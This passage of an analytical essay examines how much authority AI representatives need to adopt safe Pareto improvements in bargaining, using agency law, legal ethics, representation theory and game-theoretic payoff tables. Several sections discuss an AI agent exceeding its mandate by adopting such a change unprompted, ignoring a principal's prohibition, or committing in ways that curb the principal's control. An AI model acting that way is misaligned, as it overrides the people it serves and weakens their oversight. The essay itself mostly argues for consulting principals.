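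The founder who wants the dispute over "quickly and cheaply" but adds "sign nothing else" has ruled out an agreement that would serve her purpose. The representative might argue that she only meant to rule out a bad licence. This argument can succeed under section 2.02. An agent should give the principal's words any meaning it knows she attaches to them, and should otherwise read them as a reasonable person would, given her purpose and the circumstances. If the founder had spent the week complaining about a draft licence, the narrow reading is plausible, and the representative should proceed as if she had said nothing about other agreements. If she said "sign nothing else" after a long discussion of every way to end the dispute, she probably meant it, and section 8.09 requires the representative to obey even if another agreement would serve her purpose.

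Section 3.09 can end a representative's authority but cannot extend it. Under this rule, an agent's authority ends when circumstances arise from which it should conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the act. A founder who wanted a cheap result might well not want the lawsuit once a cheap judge is available. The representative may then have to hold off suing, but it gains no permission to hire the judge. It should put the choice to the founder. Ferreira counts asking and deliberately refraining, along with acting, among the options a good agent chooses between.

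The prohibition is the easy case, because a representative told "do not put this dispute before a private judge" cannot reasonably believe that the founder wants it to do so, however much money she would save. She may ratify the deal afterwards, but the representative had no authority at the time. Some laws make an exception for emergencies. Under a Guam statute reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Agent Disobeying Instructions*, an agent may disobey instructions if doing so is clearly in the principal's interest and there is no time to reach the principal. That exception usually would not cover hiring the retired judge, because the representative would have time to call the founder first.

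A prohibition can also cover more than its literal wording if the representative knows what the principal meant. For example, if the representative knows that the founder banned private judges because she wants a public hearing, the ban also rules out a panel of three engineers who give a binding verdict, even though the panel is not literally a private judge.

### Rules written for people

The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons. Its commentary treats a computer program as its user's tool, so section 8.09 imposes no duty on an AI representative. If the representative signs something the founder would have refused, a court may treat the signature as the company's own. The rules are therefore better evidence of how people should design and instruct representatives than of how courts will judge them.

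What a representative's mandate covers depends partly on what a reasonable person would infer. People who work for a company pick up a sense of what would outrage their employer. An AI representative may have read every email the company's founder ever sent and still lack this sense, or it may find a hint in an old message that no human agent would have noticed. A human agent who exceeds her authority may also have to pay damages or lose her job, which gives her a reason to ask when in doubt, whereas an AI representative has no savings to lose.

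Another difficulty is that, under section 8.09, an agent takes instructions from the principal and from people the principal designates, and a developer who trains a representative to look for SPIs is usually neither. Ferreira separates an agent's mandate from its ownership, since a vendor may run a system whose mandate a customer holds. The training may explain why a representative proposes the retired judge, but it does not authorise the deal. Private agency law is only an analogy for Aliceland and Bobbesia, whose parliaments would look to their constitutions and the law of treaties.

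### Why clients decide whether to settle

The closest professional parallel is a lawyer who receives a settlement offer. Under Rule 1.2(a) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most American states have adopted in some form, a lawyer must abide by the client's decision whether to settle. The rule applies even when the lawyer is right about whether to settle. If a client refuses two million dollars and the lawyer secretly accepts it, the lawyer has broken the rule even if the jury would have awarded nothing.

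Lawyers have more freedom in how they conduct a case. *Duty to Obey* (Open Textbooks, 2016) gives the example of a lawyer who refuses to let a client dictate courtroom tactics. An SPI is partly like a tactic and partly like a settlement, because the retired judge leaves open who wins but ends the lawsuit for good.

Some of the reasons for the settlement rule do not apply to SPIs. An ordinary settlement swaps an uncertain verdict for a fixed sum, and only the client can say how much risk is worth taking. A widow with a mortgage may sensibly accept an offer that an insurance company would reject. An SPI involves no such swap, because each company gets the verdict it would have got anyway.

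Another reason is that lawyers have interests of their own. Suppose a lawyer who keeps a third of the proceeds can settle now for $300,000, or go to trial and win $500,000 on average. The trial would earn the lawyer about $67,000 more but might take 400 extra hours of work, so the client may prefer the trial while the lawyer prefers to settle. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives have no such conflict of interest, and this may be true of an AI system that charges nothing per hour. But its developer could prefer fewer lawsuits for its own reasons, so this reason is weaker for AI representatives but still applies.

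The remaining reasons apply to SPIs almost unchanged. The claim belongs to the client, who may want something from the trial besides money, such as a public apology or a precedent. The choice is also hard to undo, and the lawyer can usually ask. If asking takes an hour and a wrong guess would lose the client her trial, the lawyer should ask even when 95% sure of the answer. The case for asking weakens as the number of decisions grows. A representative that finds forty small SPIs a day, each worth ten dollars, would waste its principal's time by asking about every one.

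The settlement rule therefore supports requiring representatives to consult their principals on SPIs that end a dispute or give up a right. It gives much less support to requiring consultation on every SPI, because a good part of its rationale concerns risks that SPIs do not impose.

### Trustees and delegates

Political theorists have long argued about whether someone who represents others should follow their wishes or their interests. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of independent judgment in 1774, when he told the Bristol voters who had just elected him to Parliament that he would not take binding instructions from them. He argued that such instructions would settle a question before Parliament had discussed it, and that the decision would be made by voters, sometimes three hundred miles away, who had not heard the evidence and the opposing arguments. Burke thought that a representative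 who gives up his judgment to his voters' opinion betrays them. On this view, he is their *trustee*.

Representatives that find an SPI are in a similar position. During the talks, Alice may discover a harmless substitute for war that Aliceland's parliament has never heard of. If she must follow instructions that the parliament wrote without knowing about it, the country loses the benefit of what she has learned, though that benefit is why it appointed her.

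The opposing view is that a representative should be a *delegate* who does what the voters would do if they were present. Its defenders can grant that he knows more than the voters. They object that he does not bear the consequences of his decisions, and that the voters, who do, know things about their own lives that no expert learns in a debate. If he may overrule them whenever he thinks he knows better, their only remedy is the next election, by which time the decision has taken effect. An AI representative does not face elections. Its principal can replace it, but this will not undo a binding treaty. If thousands of principals use copies of the same system, one bad theory of what people really want could mislead every copy.

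Burke's argument also applies less well to Alice and Bob than to members of Parliament. He told the voters that Parliament was an assembly of one nation with one interest, not a congress of ambassadors from hostile interests, each of whom must defend his own side. Alice and Bob are much more like the ambassadors. A defender of unprompted adoption could answer that an SPI is the one point in a negotiation at which both sides' interests coincide. This is true of the choice between a war and a harmless quarrel, but less true of the choice between two SPIs that favour different countries.

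In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued that both sides are partly right, since someone who only carries messages is not really acting for anyone, and someone who ignores the people he stands for is not representing them. She concluded that a representative should use judgment in the interest of the people he represents while remaining responsive to them. Their wishes and interests should not normally conflict. If they do, the representative owes them an explanation of why.

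Pitkin's account suits the broad instruction well, since it lets the representative use its judgment if it can explain to the founder afterwards why she should be content. For the prohibition, Pitkin's account is more permissive than agency law, because an elected politician with a good explanation may sometimes defy the voters. A politician can do so because the constitution gives him a vote of his own. By contrast, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that an AI agent using websites for someone has no entitlement of its own and is a means for its principal to exercise an existing one. If the same is true of bargaining, the founder's prohibition leaves her representative with no entitlement to exercise.

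### A robot that gives up stealing

In the cases so far, the representative has not removed any good moves from either side's options. The hardest case for a mandate is a *unilateral* SPI, in which only one representative changes how it plays. Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example is the Complicated Temptation Game, in which one robot is tempted to steal and another guards the shared resource. Both robots do better if they choose the same project.

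Stealing is better for the first robot's principal whatever the second robot does. Under tight control it brings her between 1 and 4, and refraining brings her 0. Under free access it brings her 6, and refraining brings her at most 5. Default play is therefore theft under tight control, which the SPI replaces with restraint and free access. The table gives the payoffs from the December 2021 text, with the first principal's payoff first. (The journal version gives her the higher payoff on Project 1 instead of Project 2, which does not affect the argument.)

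| Projects chosen | Default play: steal, tight control | SPI: refrain, free access | First robot's score under the SPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 | 2 |
| First chooses 1, second chooses 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1 |
| First chooses 2, second chooses 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| Both choose 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 | 4 |

Both principals gain in every row, provided the robots choose the same projects as before. The scores in the last column are meant to ensure that they do. Under default play, if the second robot chooses Project 2, the first principal gets 3 more when her robot also chooses it than when it doesn't. Without stealing, the difference in her real payoffs is only 2. A robot that played by those payoffs might therefore be less likely to choose Project 2. If both robots ended up on Project 1, she would get 3, whereas default play might have given her 4. To protect her, the robot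 has to score the outcomes as if it were still stealing.

A principal reading a log of her robot's actions would find two that each look like sabotage when viewed alone. The robot had free access to a resource and took 5 for her, though it could have brought her 6 by stealing. It also bargained as if an outcome worth 3 to her were worth only 1. But a robot willing to steal would never have had free access, and she would have had 4 at most.

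She might also complain that her robot was too generous. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that it could instead have committed itself to refrain and to work on Project 2. The second robot's best reply would then be to leave access free and join it there, which would bring her 5 for certain. But they add that the other side may not play its best reply to a commitment it finds unfair. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Standard theory predicts that the second player will accept even a tiny share, but in experiments people often end up splitting the money equally. The other side might also refuse in order to build a reputation for resisting coercion. The risk of refusal is a good reason to prefer the SPI, but how hard to push an opponent is a judgment that different principals would make differently.

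A more serious problem is that the commitment limits the principal's control over her robot. The second robot will free access only if it expects the first to keep refraining from stealing. If it has doubts and keeps access restricted, refraining brings both principals 0. But under section 3.10 of the Restatement, a principal can revoke an agent's authority at any time, whatever the two have agreed. If the first principal can still order her robot to steal once access is free, the second robot has strong reason not to free it. The SPI works only if she cannot give that order. She can choose to limit her own options by making the commitment herself, as people do when they sign a contract, but a robot that makes it unprompted makes that choice for her. Even a broad instruction to do well for her is weak evidence that she wanted her options limited.

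### Outcomes, options and goals

The SPIs discussed so far make three kinds of change. Renegotiation changes only an outcome. Disarmament changes the options that a representative considers. The altered scores in the robot game, like a surrogate goal, change what the representative pursues.

A change of outcome usually needs the least explicit authority. The principal can compare the substitute with the conflict it replaced, and if the mandate allowed the representative to start that conflict, the authority to choose a milder version may well be incidental to it. Referring the dispute to the retired judge is harder to authorise than most such changes because it also removes the right to go to court.

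Giving up options requires more trust from the principal, since an unarmed Aliceland depends on Bobbesia being unarmed too. However, a principal can see whether its representative has kept to such a change. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* calls commitments not to take certain actions *disarmament*, which is one of three kinds of promise in the paper whose breach others can detect by watching the game. Aliceland's parliament could use the same evidence to tell whether Alice and Bobbesia had each disarmed.

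A change of goals needs the clearest authority, because it is the hardest change for the principal to observe and may have the widest effects. Many different goals can lead to the same action, so the principal may not be able to tell from the representative's behaviour which goal it has. If the change lasts, it will also guide the representative in situations that nobody analysed when proving that the SPI was safe. For example, a representative that has learned to avoid the burning of money may later spend its principal's money to stop a stranger from burning his own.

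How long the change lasts can matter more than whether it counts as a change of goals. The robot in the Complicated Temptation Game could use its altered scores to choose a project one afternoon and then drop them, which is closer to following a rule than to adopting a new goal. A principal might reasonably let the robot decide whether to do that but insist on approving any lasting goal. The same principal might worry more about disarming on a hostile border, even for an afternoon, than about either of these changes.

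## Choosing between improvements that favour different principals

A representative with clear authority to replace a conflict may still have several replacements to choose from. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this by giving both countries in the Demand Game a second way to demand the desert without an army. If both use it, Aliceland annexes the desert peacefully. Suppose this is worth 2 to Aliceland and 0 to Bobbesia, the same as when Aliceland wins the desert in other ways. The parliaments could then replace a war, worth −3 to each, with either the unarmed quarrel, worth 1 to each, or the annexation. Both replacements are SPIs, but Aliceland prefers the annexation and Bobbesia prefers the quarrel.

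This is the *selection problem*. It weakens the argument that no principal could object, because that argument only compares an SPI with default play. Bobbesia can also compare one SPI with another, and complain that its representative settled for a payoff of 0 when 1 was possible. If Alice and Bob each hold out for the SPI that favours their own side, neither SPI takes effect and war is possible again.

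Picking an SPI therefore means dividing the gains, but this alone doesn't put the choice outside a representative's mandate. Aliceland's parliament told Alice to make whatever demands she thinks best, and insisting on the annexation is a demand. However, she can no longer defend her choice by saying that her principal had nothing at stake in it.

### Chicken with Concede

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) study SPIs that involve payments. Their first example is a version of Chicken, a game in which two drivers race towards each other. Each does best by driving on ("Dare") while the other swerves, but if both dare, they crash. In "Chicken with Concede", Player 2 can also give in completely. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

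| Player 1 ↓ / Player 2 → | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 always gets more from swerving than from conceding, so by the dominance assumption its representative never concedes. Conceding produces a total of 8, and no other outcome produces more than 6. Both players could therefore gain if Player 2 conceded and Player 1 shared the proceeds.

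A *token game* makes this possible. The players first sign a binding agreement about what they will do in the real game after each possible result of a second game, whose moves have no effect of their own. Each side then writes "Dare" or "Swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. The agreement converts the result into real actions and payments, which gives the token game these payoffs:

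| Player 1 ↓ / Player 2 → | Token Dare | Token Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Token Dare | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| Token Swerve | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

The token game replaces each payoff *v* in the original game with 0.5*v* + 2.5. A crash goes from −9 to −2, 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4, and 5 stays at 5. The token game is therefore isomorphic to Chicken without Concede, and by the isomorphism assumption the representatives will play it the same way. Since no payoff falls, the token game is a safe Pareto improvement.

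The agreement must also be able to deliver these payoffs. Unless both players write "Dare", Player 1 dares and Player 2 concedes in the real game, for payoffs of 8 and 0. Player 1 then pays Player 2 an amount that depends on what they wrote. The payment is 3 if only Player 1 wrote "Dare", which leaves them with 5 and 3. It is 5 if only Player 2 wrote "Dare", and 4 if both wrote "Swerve". If both write "Dare", they hold a lottery in which they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average of −2 each. Lotteries and payments can deliver any pair of payoffs whose total lies between the lowest and highest totals in the original game, which here are −18 and 8. The token game's totals are −4, 8, 8 and 8, so the agreement can deliver all of its payoffs.

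Many other token games pass the same test. One that is not in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's paper leaves Player 1's payoffs unchanged and applies 0.5*v* + 2.5 only to Player 2's.

| Result | Default play | Both players' payoffs changed | Only Player 2's changed | Total in the last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | −9, −2 | −11 |
| Only Player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | 5, 3 | 8 |
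| Only Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | 1, 5 | 6 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 3, 4 | 7 |

All four totals lie between −18 and 8, so the players can achieve them. Rescaling only one player's payoffs leaves a game isomorphic to the original. Player 1 never does worse than under default play, and Player 2 does better in three of the four cases. This is therefore also an SPI, although Player 1 gains nothing from it.

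This SPI would be hard to explain to Player 1. To deliver −9 and −2 when both write "Dare", the players could crash with probability 17/24 and otherwise swerve, which averages −5.5 each, and Player 1 could then pay 3.5 to Player 2. If Player 1's representative agreed to this, Player 1 would probably crash and then owe the other driver money. The representative could truthfully say that Player 1 was no worse off than under default play. A mirror-image SPI gives all the gains to Player 1.

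An even-handed representative would still have to choose between SPIs. Adding 1 to every payoff is another SPI, with totals of −16, 8, 8 and 8. Like Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version, it treats the players alike, but it raises the crash payoff only from −9 to −8, while whoever wins gets 6 instead of 5. Player 1 does better under it on average only if the chance that Player 1 wins is greater than the chance that Player 2 wins plus six times the chance of a crash. The players adopted an SPI to avoid making such forecasts, but now they need them to choose between two SPIs. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge this problem and suggest that players of a symmetric game may naturally settle on a symmetric SPI, but here both candidates are symmetric.

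### Lotteries, burned money, payments and bets

Oesterheld and Conitzer's SPIs give representatives artificial scores to pursue. In the token games above, representatives pursue their principals' real payoffs, so nobody has to verify what the other side's representative is pursuing. But these agreements commit the principals to do more, and a representative needs wider authority to sign them.

Even a token game without payments may commit a principal to a gamble. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* applies one to two countries disputing a newly navigable seaway, each of which expects a payoff of 5. The token game keeps the winner's payoff at 5 on average and raises the loser's from 0 to 2. It does this by holding a lottery between two outcomes that default play would never reach. The winner gets 8 with probability 2/3 and −1 with probability 1/3, so a country that would have had 5 for certain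 can end up with −1. The change is still an SPI if the payoffs correctly reflect the country's attitude to risk, but its representative may have to guess what that attitude is.

The second method is to burn money, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld show can create SPIs where lotteries alone cannot. In one of their games, burning raises Player 1's payoff in one outcome from 4 to 5 and leaves Player 2's at 0. The players choose actions that pay 5 each, and Player 2 then destroys its own 5. If Player 2 kept the money, the token game would no longer be isomorphic to the original, and the representatives might play it differently. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that whenever a two-player game has no SPI without burning, burning can benefit at most one of the players. Player 2's representative would therefore be destroying its principal's money entirely for Player 1's benefit, which would be very hard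 to call "incidental" to an instruction to get good terms.

Payments are more familiar, and an ordinary spending limit would restrict them, but they can still be one-sided. Suppose that Chicken has no Concede option and that winning is worth 6 to Player 1 but only 5 to Player 2. The best SPI with payments turns each of Player 1's payoffs *v* into 0.8*v* + 1.2 and leaves Player 2's unchanged. If Player 2 would have won, the players let Player 1 win instead, and Player 1 pays 4 to Player 2, which leaves Player 1 with 2 and Player 2 with 5. No other SPI with payments would benefit Player 2 either.

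The last method uses an outside buyer. In ordinary Chicken, where winning is worth 5 to both players, every outcome except the crash totals 6, and no SPI with payments exists. But the players can agree that both will swerve whatever they write on their papers, and use the token game only to settle who owes what. Beforehand, they sell a contract under which each owes the holder 12 if both write "Dare". Each gets 3 from swerving, so paying 12 leaves each with −9, the same as in a crash. A buyer who thinks each player will write "Dare" with probability 1/6 expects 24 × 1/36 = 2/3 from the contract. If the buyer pays that much, each player gains 1/3 whatever happens, and nobody crashes.

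The players must not make other commitments before the sale, because these might raise the price, and they must not learn the price until they have played. The buyer must not influence play. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe the contract as the reverse of insurance, since the players receive a fixed sum first and pay out if things go badly. This method requires more authority than the other three, because a representative that arranged it without instruction would be selling a financial product in its principal's name and replacing the risk of a crash with the risk of a debt to a stranger.

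Sauerberg and Oesterheld also work out when each method is available. With payments, an SPI exists if default play cannot reach any outcome with the highest total payoff in the game, as in Chicken with Concede. If default play can reach such outcomes, an SPI exists only if one player gets the same payoff in all of them, that payoff is the best or worst that default play could give that player, and default play could also give that player a different payoff. With burning, in a two-player game, an SPI that keeps the structure of the original exists if default play cannot reach any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither player could do better without the other doing worse. It also exists if default play can reach exactly one efficient pair of payoffs, this pair is the best result for at least one player, and that player could also get a different payoff. The outside contract works in almost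 all games. If a buyer considers every outcome of default play possible, the contract fails only when those outcomes all have the same total payoff and no dominated action would produce a higher total.

For burning and payments, a standard technique, linear programming, quickly finds the best SPI for whichever goal it is given. It can maximise one player's average gain as easily as the smaller of the two players' gains. Each representative could therefore readily find the SPI that most favours its own principal.

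### How often the players disagree

To compare the methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player, 350,000 in all. They drew every payoff at random between 0 and 1, deleted the dominated actions, and treated the remaining outcomes as equally likely when valuing an SPI. The last column below covers only games in which the players favour different SPIs. It shows a player's gain from the other player's favourite SPI as a share of the most they could gain from any SPI.

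| Method | An SPI exists | Only one player can gain | Both favour the same SPI | They favour different SPIs | Gain under the other's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered scores (Oesterheld and Conitzer) | 6.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 0.2% | 46% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% | 15% |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 2.6% | 4.9% | 3.2% | 14% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 9% |

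Payments make safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) far more common, but in 71% of the games that have an SPI with payments, only one player can gain. When both players can gain, they usually prefer different SPIs. With altered scores, the players almost always agree on the best SPI.

The last column also bears on Oesterheld and Conitzer's suggestion that a player can avoid the selection problem by being "dove-ish". This means accepting whatever SPI the other side demands, provided it can't be safely improved further. In many games every such SPI benefits both sides, so the dove still gains. But in the random games with payments, a dove whose favourite differed from its opponent's would have received about 9% of its possible gain. With the Nash bargaining solution, a standard compromise that maximises the product of the players' gains, each would have received 62% on average. A representative might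 reasonably yield when the alternative is war, but its principal could fairly ask why it hadn't tried for the compromise.

These percentages are better for comparing methods than for predicting real negotiations. Payoffs in real disputes are not independent random numbers, although Sauerberg and Oesterheld found a similar pattern with a different random distribution. The 0% for altered scores is partly because random decimals never tie exactly, whereas real payoffs can. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also assume that both players know what each SPI is worth to the other. In practice, that value depends on private forecasts, which each side has an incentive to misstate.

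### Offering a set of improvements

According to *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), one attraction of SPIs is that they can reduce the losses from conflict without requiring the parties to agree on what is fair. The selection problem threatens this advantage because the parties may need a standard of fairness to choose between SPIs. The main reply is in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025), which shows that, under certain assumptions, each side can secure a minimum payoff without first agreeing on one SPI.

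In their example, two people let AI assistants choose a time for a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. This may happen because each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite, expecting the other to give way. Simple renegotiation might not help, because it requires both sides to propose the same substitute, and they could disagree again about which one to propose.

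DiGiovanni and colleagues have each program offer a set of substitutes instead:

1. The programs work out what their default demands would lead to.
2. Each announces a set of outcomes it would accept instead, none of them worse for anyone than the default result. What it includes may depend on how the other program chooses its set.
3. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap that cannot be improved for one player without hurting the other, within the overlap. If they don't overlap, the default result stands.

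Letting a set depend on the other program matters because an unconditional offer can leave a player worse off. Offering a modest outcome might help the player avoid a worse one against a stubborn opponent, but against a more generous opponent, the rule might select it over one the player would have preferred.

Each player's guaranteed minimum is the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this pair of payoffs the *Pareto meet minimum*. For the meeting, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them, so the minimum is 1 for each person. Slot 3 gives each person exactly 1.

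DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player whose program would leave someone below this floor expects to do no worse by adding certain outcomes to its set. These outcomes give the player at least its own floor and raise the other player to its floor but no further. They run from slot 3 to slot 1 for the first assistant, and from slot 3 to slot 2 for the second. If both assistants add them, their sets overlap at slot 3, so nobody misses the meeting.

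The players still need a common rule for picking from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that choosing this rule is like agreeing on which side of the road to drive on. Any result that is possible under one rule is possible under another if the players narrow their sets, so neither side has a reason to fight over the rule.

The theorem has demanding conditions. Both players must take part, and their programs must be able to read each other's code exactly, recognise that the other follows the same template, and know every payoff. Being no worse off doesn't by itself give a player a reason to add outcomes, so DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that indifferent players will include more. The rule for picking an outcome must also not leave anyone worse off when the players add outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the one it would otherwise have picked.

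The conditions on beliefs are harder to judge. Each player must be certain that programs that never renegotiate will treat a renegotiating program as they would have treated its default version. Each must also be certain that the other side won't respond to the added outcomes by withdrawing offers of its own. DiGiovanni and colleagues defend this second assumption by pointing out that no added outcome is both better for the other side and worse for the player adding it. But an assistant that would have offered slot 1 only to avoid a missed meeting has less reason to offer it to an opponent that will settle for slot 3. The theorem gives no guarantee without this assumption, which is related to *participation independence*, under which a side demands the same as it would if its counterpart had refused the SPI.

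The assumptions also don't guarantee anything above the floor. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove this for bargaining games in which the players can renegotiate for any fixed number of rounds and must make some progress in each. If each player thinks the other will probably offer nearly everything in the last round, each makes only tiny offers to avoid spoiling that chance. Every round improves on the one before, but the players can still finish arbitrarily close to the floor. Players with less optimistic beliefs may do much better.

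### Whether the floor is neutral

A representative that secures only the floor has a good defence, because its principal gets at least as much as it would have got by giving in to its least favourite efficient deal. At slot 3, neither person gets the slot they wanted most. Settling on that slot is a much smaller distributive choice than picking one of the token games for Chicken.

Stopping at slot 3 is still a choice, because slot 1 would give the first person 2 more without leaving the second worse off, and slot 2 would do the reverse. A coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would give each person an average of 2. A representative that stops at slot 3 has decided that avoiding a dispute over the extra 2 is worth more than trying to get it. If it offers more than the floor requires, it must decide how generous to be, and DiGiovanni and colleagues warn that offering the other side something better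 gives that side a reason to hold out for it.

The floor also depends on which outcomes count as available. In Chicken, the lowest efficient payoff is 1 for each player without Concede, but adding Concede lowers Player 2's to 0, even though Player 2 would never concede by default. Unlimited payments, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld allow, remove the floor because every division of the total of 8 is then efficient, including one that leaves Player 2 with −1,000 and Player 1 with 1,008. The two representatives must therefore agree on what the players could do before they can fall back on the floor, but Player 2's representative has a reason to exclude Concede and Player 1's has a reason to include it.

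## How the prospect of milder conflict changes demands

A negotiator who is free to concede often does. Schelling (1980) therefore argues in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a principal can gain by sending an agent who is unable to concede. The agent's instructions must be difficult or impossible to change, and the other side must be able to see this. For example, American diplomats who are free to concede may do so on disputed points because their partners believe that the United States would rather concede than end the talks. If a law fixes the diplomats' position, and Congress will not meet in time to change it, their partners have to take the position seriously.

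A principal can lose this advantage if its representative is known to soften conflicts. Suppose the founder in the patent dispute wants a licence fee of two million dollars, and a court would award her one million on average. Suing would cost her three million, so nobody would believe a threat to sue that she could still withdraw. But if her representative must sue when the talks fail, refusing would cost the other company four million dollars (three million in fees and one million in expected damages), so it pays the two million. If the company instead expects the representative to propose the retired judge, refusing costs it only about one million. It therefore refuses, and the founder gets one million through the judge's award instead of the two million licence fee.

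Defenders of SPIs reply that this could not happen under a true SPI, because the other company would have to bargain as if it still faced the lawsuit. It would pay the two million as before, and the judge would hear the case only if the talks were going to fail anyway. DiGiovanni calls an arrangement *demand-preserving* if each side makes the same demands under the SPI as in its original strategy. The only change is then that failed talks do less harm.

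In the symmetric equilibrium of the Demand Game, Aliceland and Bobbesia each demand the desert with probability 1/4. Suppose they agree to limit any war, so that each would get −1 from it instead of −3.

| Payoff from war | How the countries respond | Chance that each demands | Chance of war | Average payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | (default play) | 25% | 6% | 0.75 |
| −1 | Demand as often as before | 25% | 6% | 0.88 |
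| −1 | Adjust to the milder war | 50% | 25% | 0.50 |

If the countries adjust, each makes demands half the time in the new symmetric equilibrium, because demanding and refraining then both give an average payoff of 0.5. War does less damage but becomes four times as likely, and both countries end up worse off than if they had never limited it. This does not always happen. If Bobbesia was always going to give way, for example, a milder war changes nothing.

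In a similar effect, which insurers call *moral hazard*, people take more risks when someone else will cover the damage. Schelling suggests that the first driver to become fully and visibly insured may get the right of way in traffic, because that driver no longer has a reason to avoid a crash and the other has to yield.

### The caravan and the bandits

Vojtěch Kovařík, who works on game theory and AI safety, has argued that principals will find it hard to keep demands the same once they know about SPIs. Oesterheld and Conitzer's assumptions imply that a given representative plays the modified game as it would have played the original. Under those assumptions, a principal who expects an SPI to soften any conflict could still choose a tougher representative or give it tougher orders.

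Kovařík's example is a caravan carrying goods worth $10 through a forest full of bandits. Each side needs $1 worth of food, although bandits who leave the caravan alone can forage for theirs. The caravan then keeps 9 and the bandits get 0. If the bandits ambush the caravan and it gives in, the commotion ruins $2 worth of goods, and the sides split the rest, which leaves each with 3 after food. If the caravan resists, the fight destroys the goods and injures both sides, for a payoff of −2 each. Kovařík assumes that by default the bandits attack and the caravan gives in. (In other equilibria the caravan would resist at least 60% of the time, and the bandits stay away.)

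Under the SPI, the bandits come unarmed and the caravan responds as if they had weapons. If the caravan would have given in to armed bandits, it still gives in, but no goods are lost and each side gets 4 instead of 3. If it would have resisted, it leaves with all its goods and gets 9, while the bandits lose only the cost of their food and get −1. In both cases, both sides do better than they would have if the bandits had come armed.

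But the merchant who owns the caravan gives it orders before it leaves, and the bandits' leader decides beforehand whether to use the SPI. These choices form a separate game, in which the merchant's payoff is listed first.

| Merchant's order ↓ / Bandits → | Attack armed | Use the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

The bandits do better with the SPI whatever the merchant orders. They get −1 instead of −2 if he orders the caravan to resist, and 4 instead of 3 if he doesn't. The merchant can work this out, so he orders the caravan to resist and gets 9 instead of 4. This is the only equilibrium, and it leaves the bandits with −1, when they would have had 3 if nobody had heard of SPIs.

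Most people will not mind if banditry becomes unprofitable. If the bandits can earn 1 by farming, they will leave the forest, and the road will be safe. But Kovařík also considers rangers who keep the forest clear of monsters and depend on the caravan for their income. The payoffs are the same except that a caravan travelling without rangers gets −1. The rangers expect the merchant to refuse to pay, so they take up farming and earn 1. The merchant then keeps his caravan at home and gets 0. Each would have got 3 without the SPI.

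Kovařík concludes that an SPI works fully as intended only if everyone acts outside the negotiation as if SPIs did not exist. He imagines a fairy whose existence nobody suspected. She appears once the principals have sent out their representatives and can no longer influence them, and she offers a contract that replaces bad outcomes with better ones. Real principals will often know about SPIs in advance. Even principals who don't intend to exploit them will gradually end up with stubborn representatives if they simply keep the ones that bring in the most and SPIs have left stubbornness with little downside.

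Oesterheld replied that he and Conitzer already knew that SPIs need such an assumption, and that it is less unrealistic than Kovařík suggests. He agreed that it would be a problem if he planned to hand his affairs to an AI system in twenty years and made different decisions in the meantime because of the SPI. But the assumption is easier to satisfy in an isolated dispute. Suppose two people each send a lawyer to negotiate, and contracts tie the lawyers' pay to the artificial scores of the modified game. The lawyers may know that a clash in this game does their clients no harm, but it still reduces their own pay, so a lawyer has a good reason to ignore a client who begs him never to give in.

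The client could still hire a more aggressive lawyer to begin with. Oesterheld doubted that clients could easily tell how aggressive lawyers are, and thought they might hire their usual one. Kovařík suspected that people are better at judging this than they realise. His suspicion seems more plausible for AI representatives, because a company could put several systems through a thousand practice negotiations and choose the one that concedes least.

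The merchant could also promise to choose the caravan's orders as if all bandits came armed, which is stronger than promising only that the caravan will treat unarmed bandits like armed ones. He would then order it to give in, and each side would get 4. Kovařík accepted that this would work but could not see how anyone would make such a promise credible, since the merchant would have to show what he would have done in a world without SPIs. If the two sides meet repeatedly, the bandits can protect themselves by returning to their weapons whenever the caravan resists. In a single meeting, they might do better to commit visibly to staying armed. The caravan then gives in and both get 3, so the fear of higher demands has kept both sides from benefiting from the SPI.

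### Participation and foreknowledge

DiGiovanni distinguishes two conditions that a side might have to meet before its counterpart would join an SPI. *Participation independence* means that the side demands the same whether or not the counterpart joins. *Foreknowledge independence* means that the side demands the same as it would if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would refuse.

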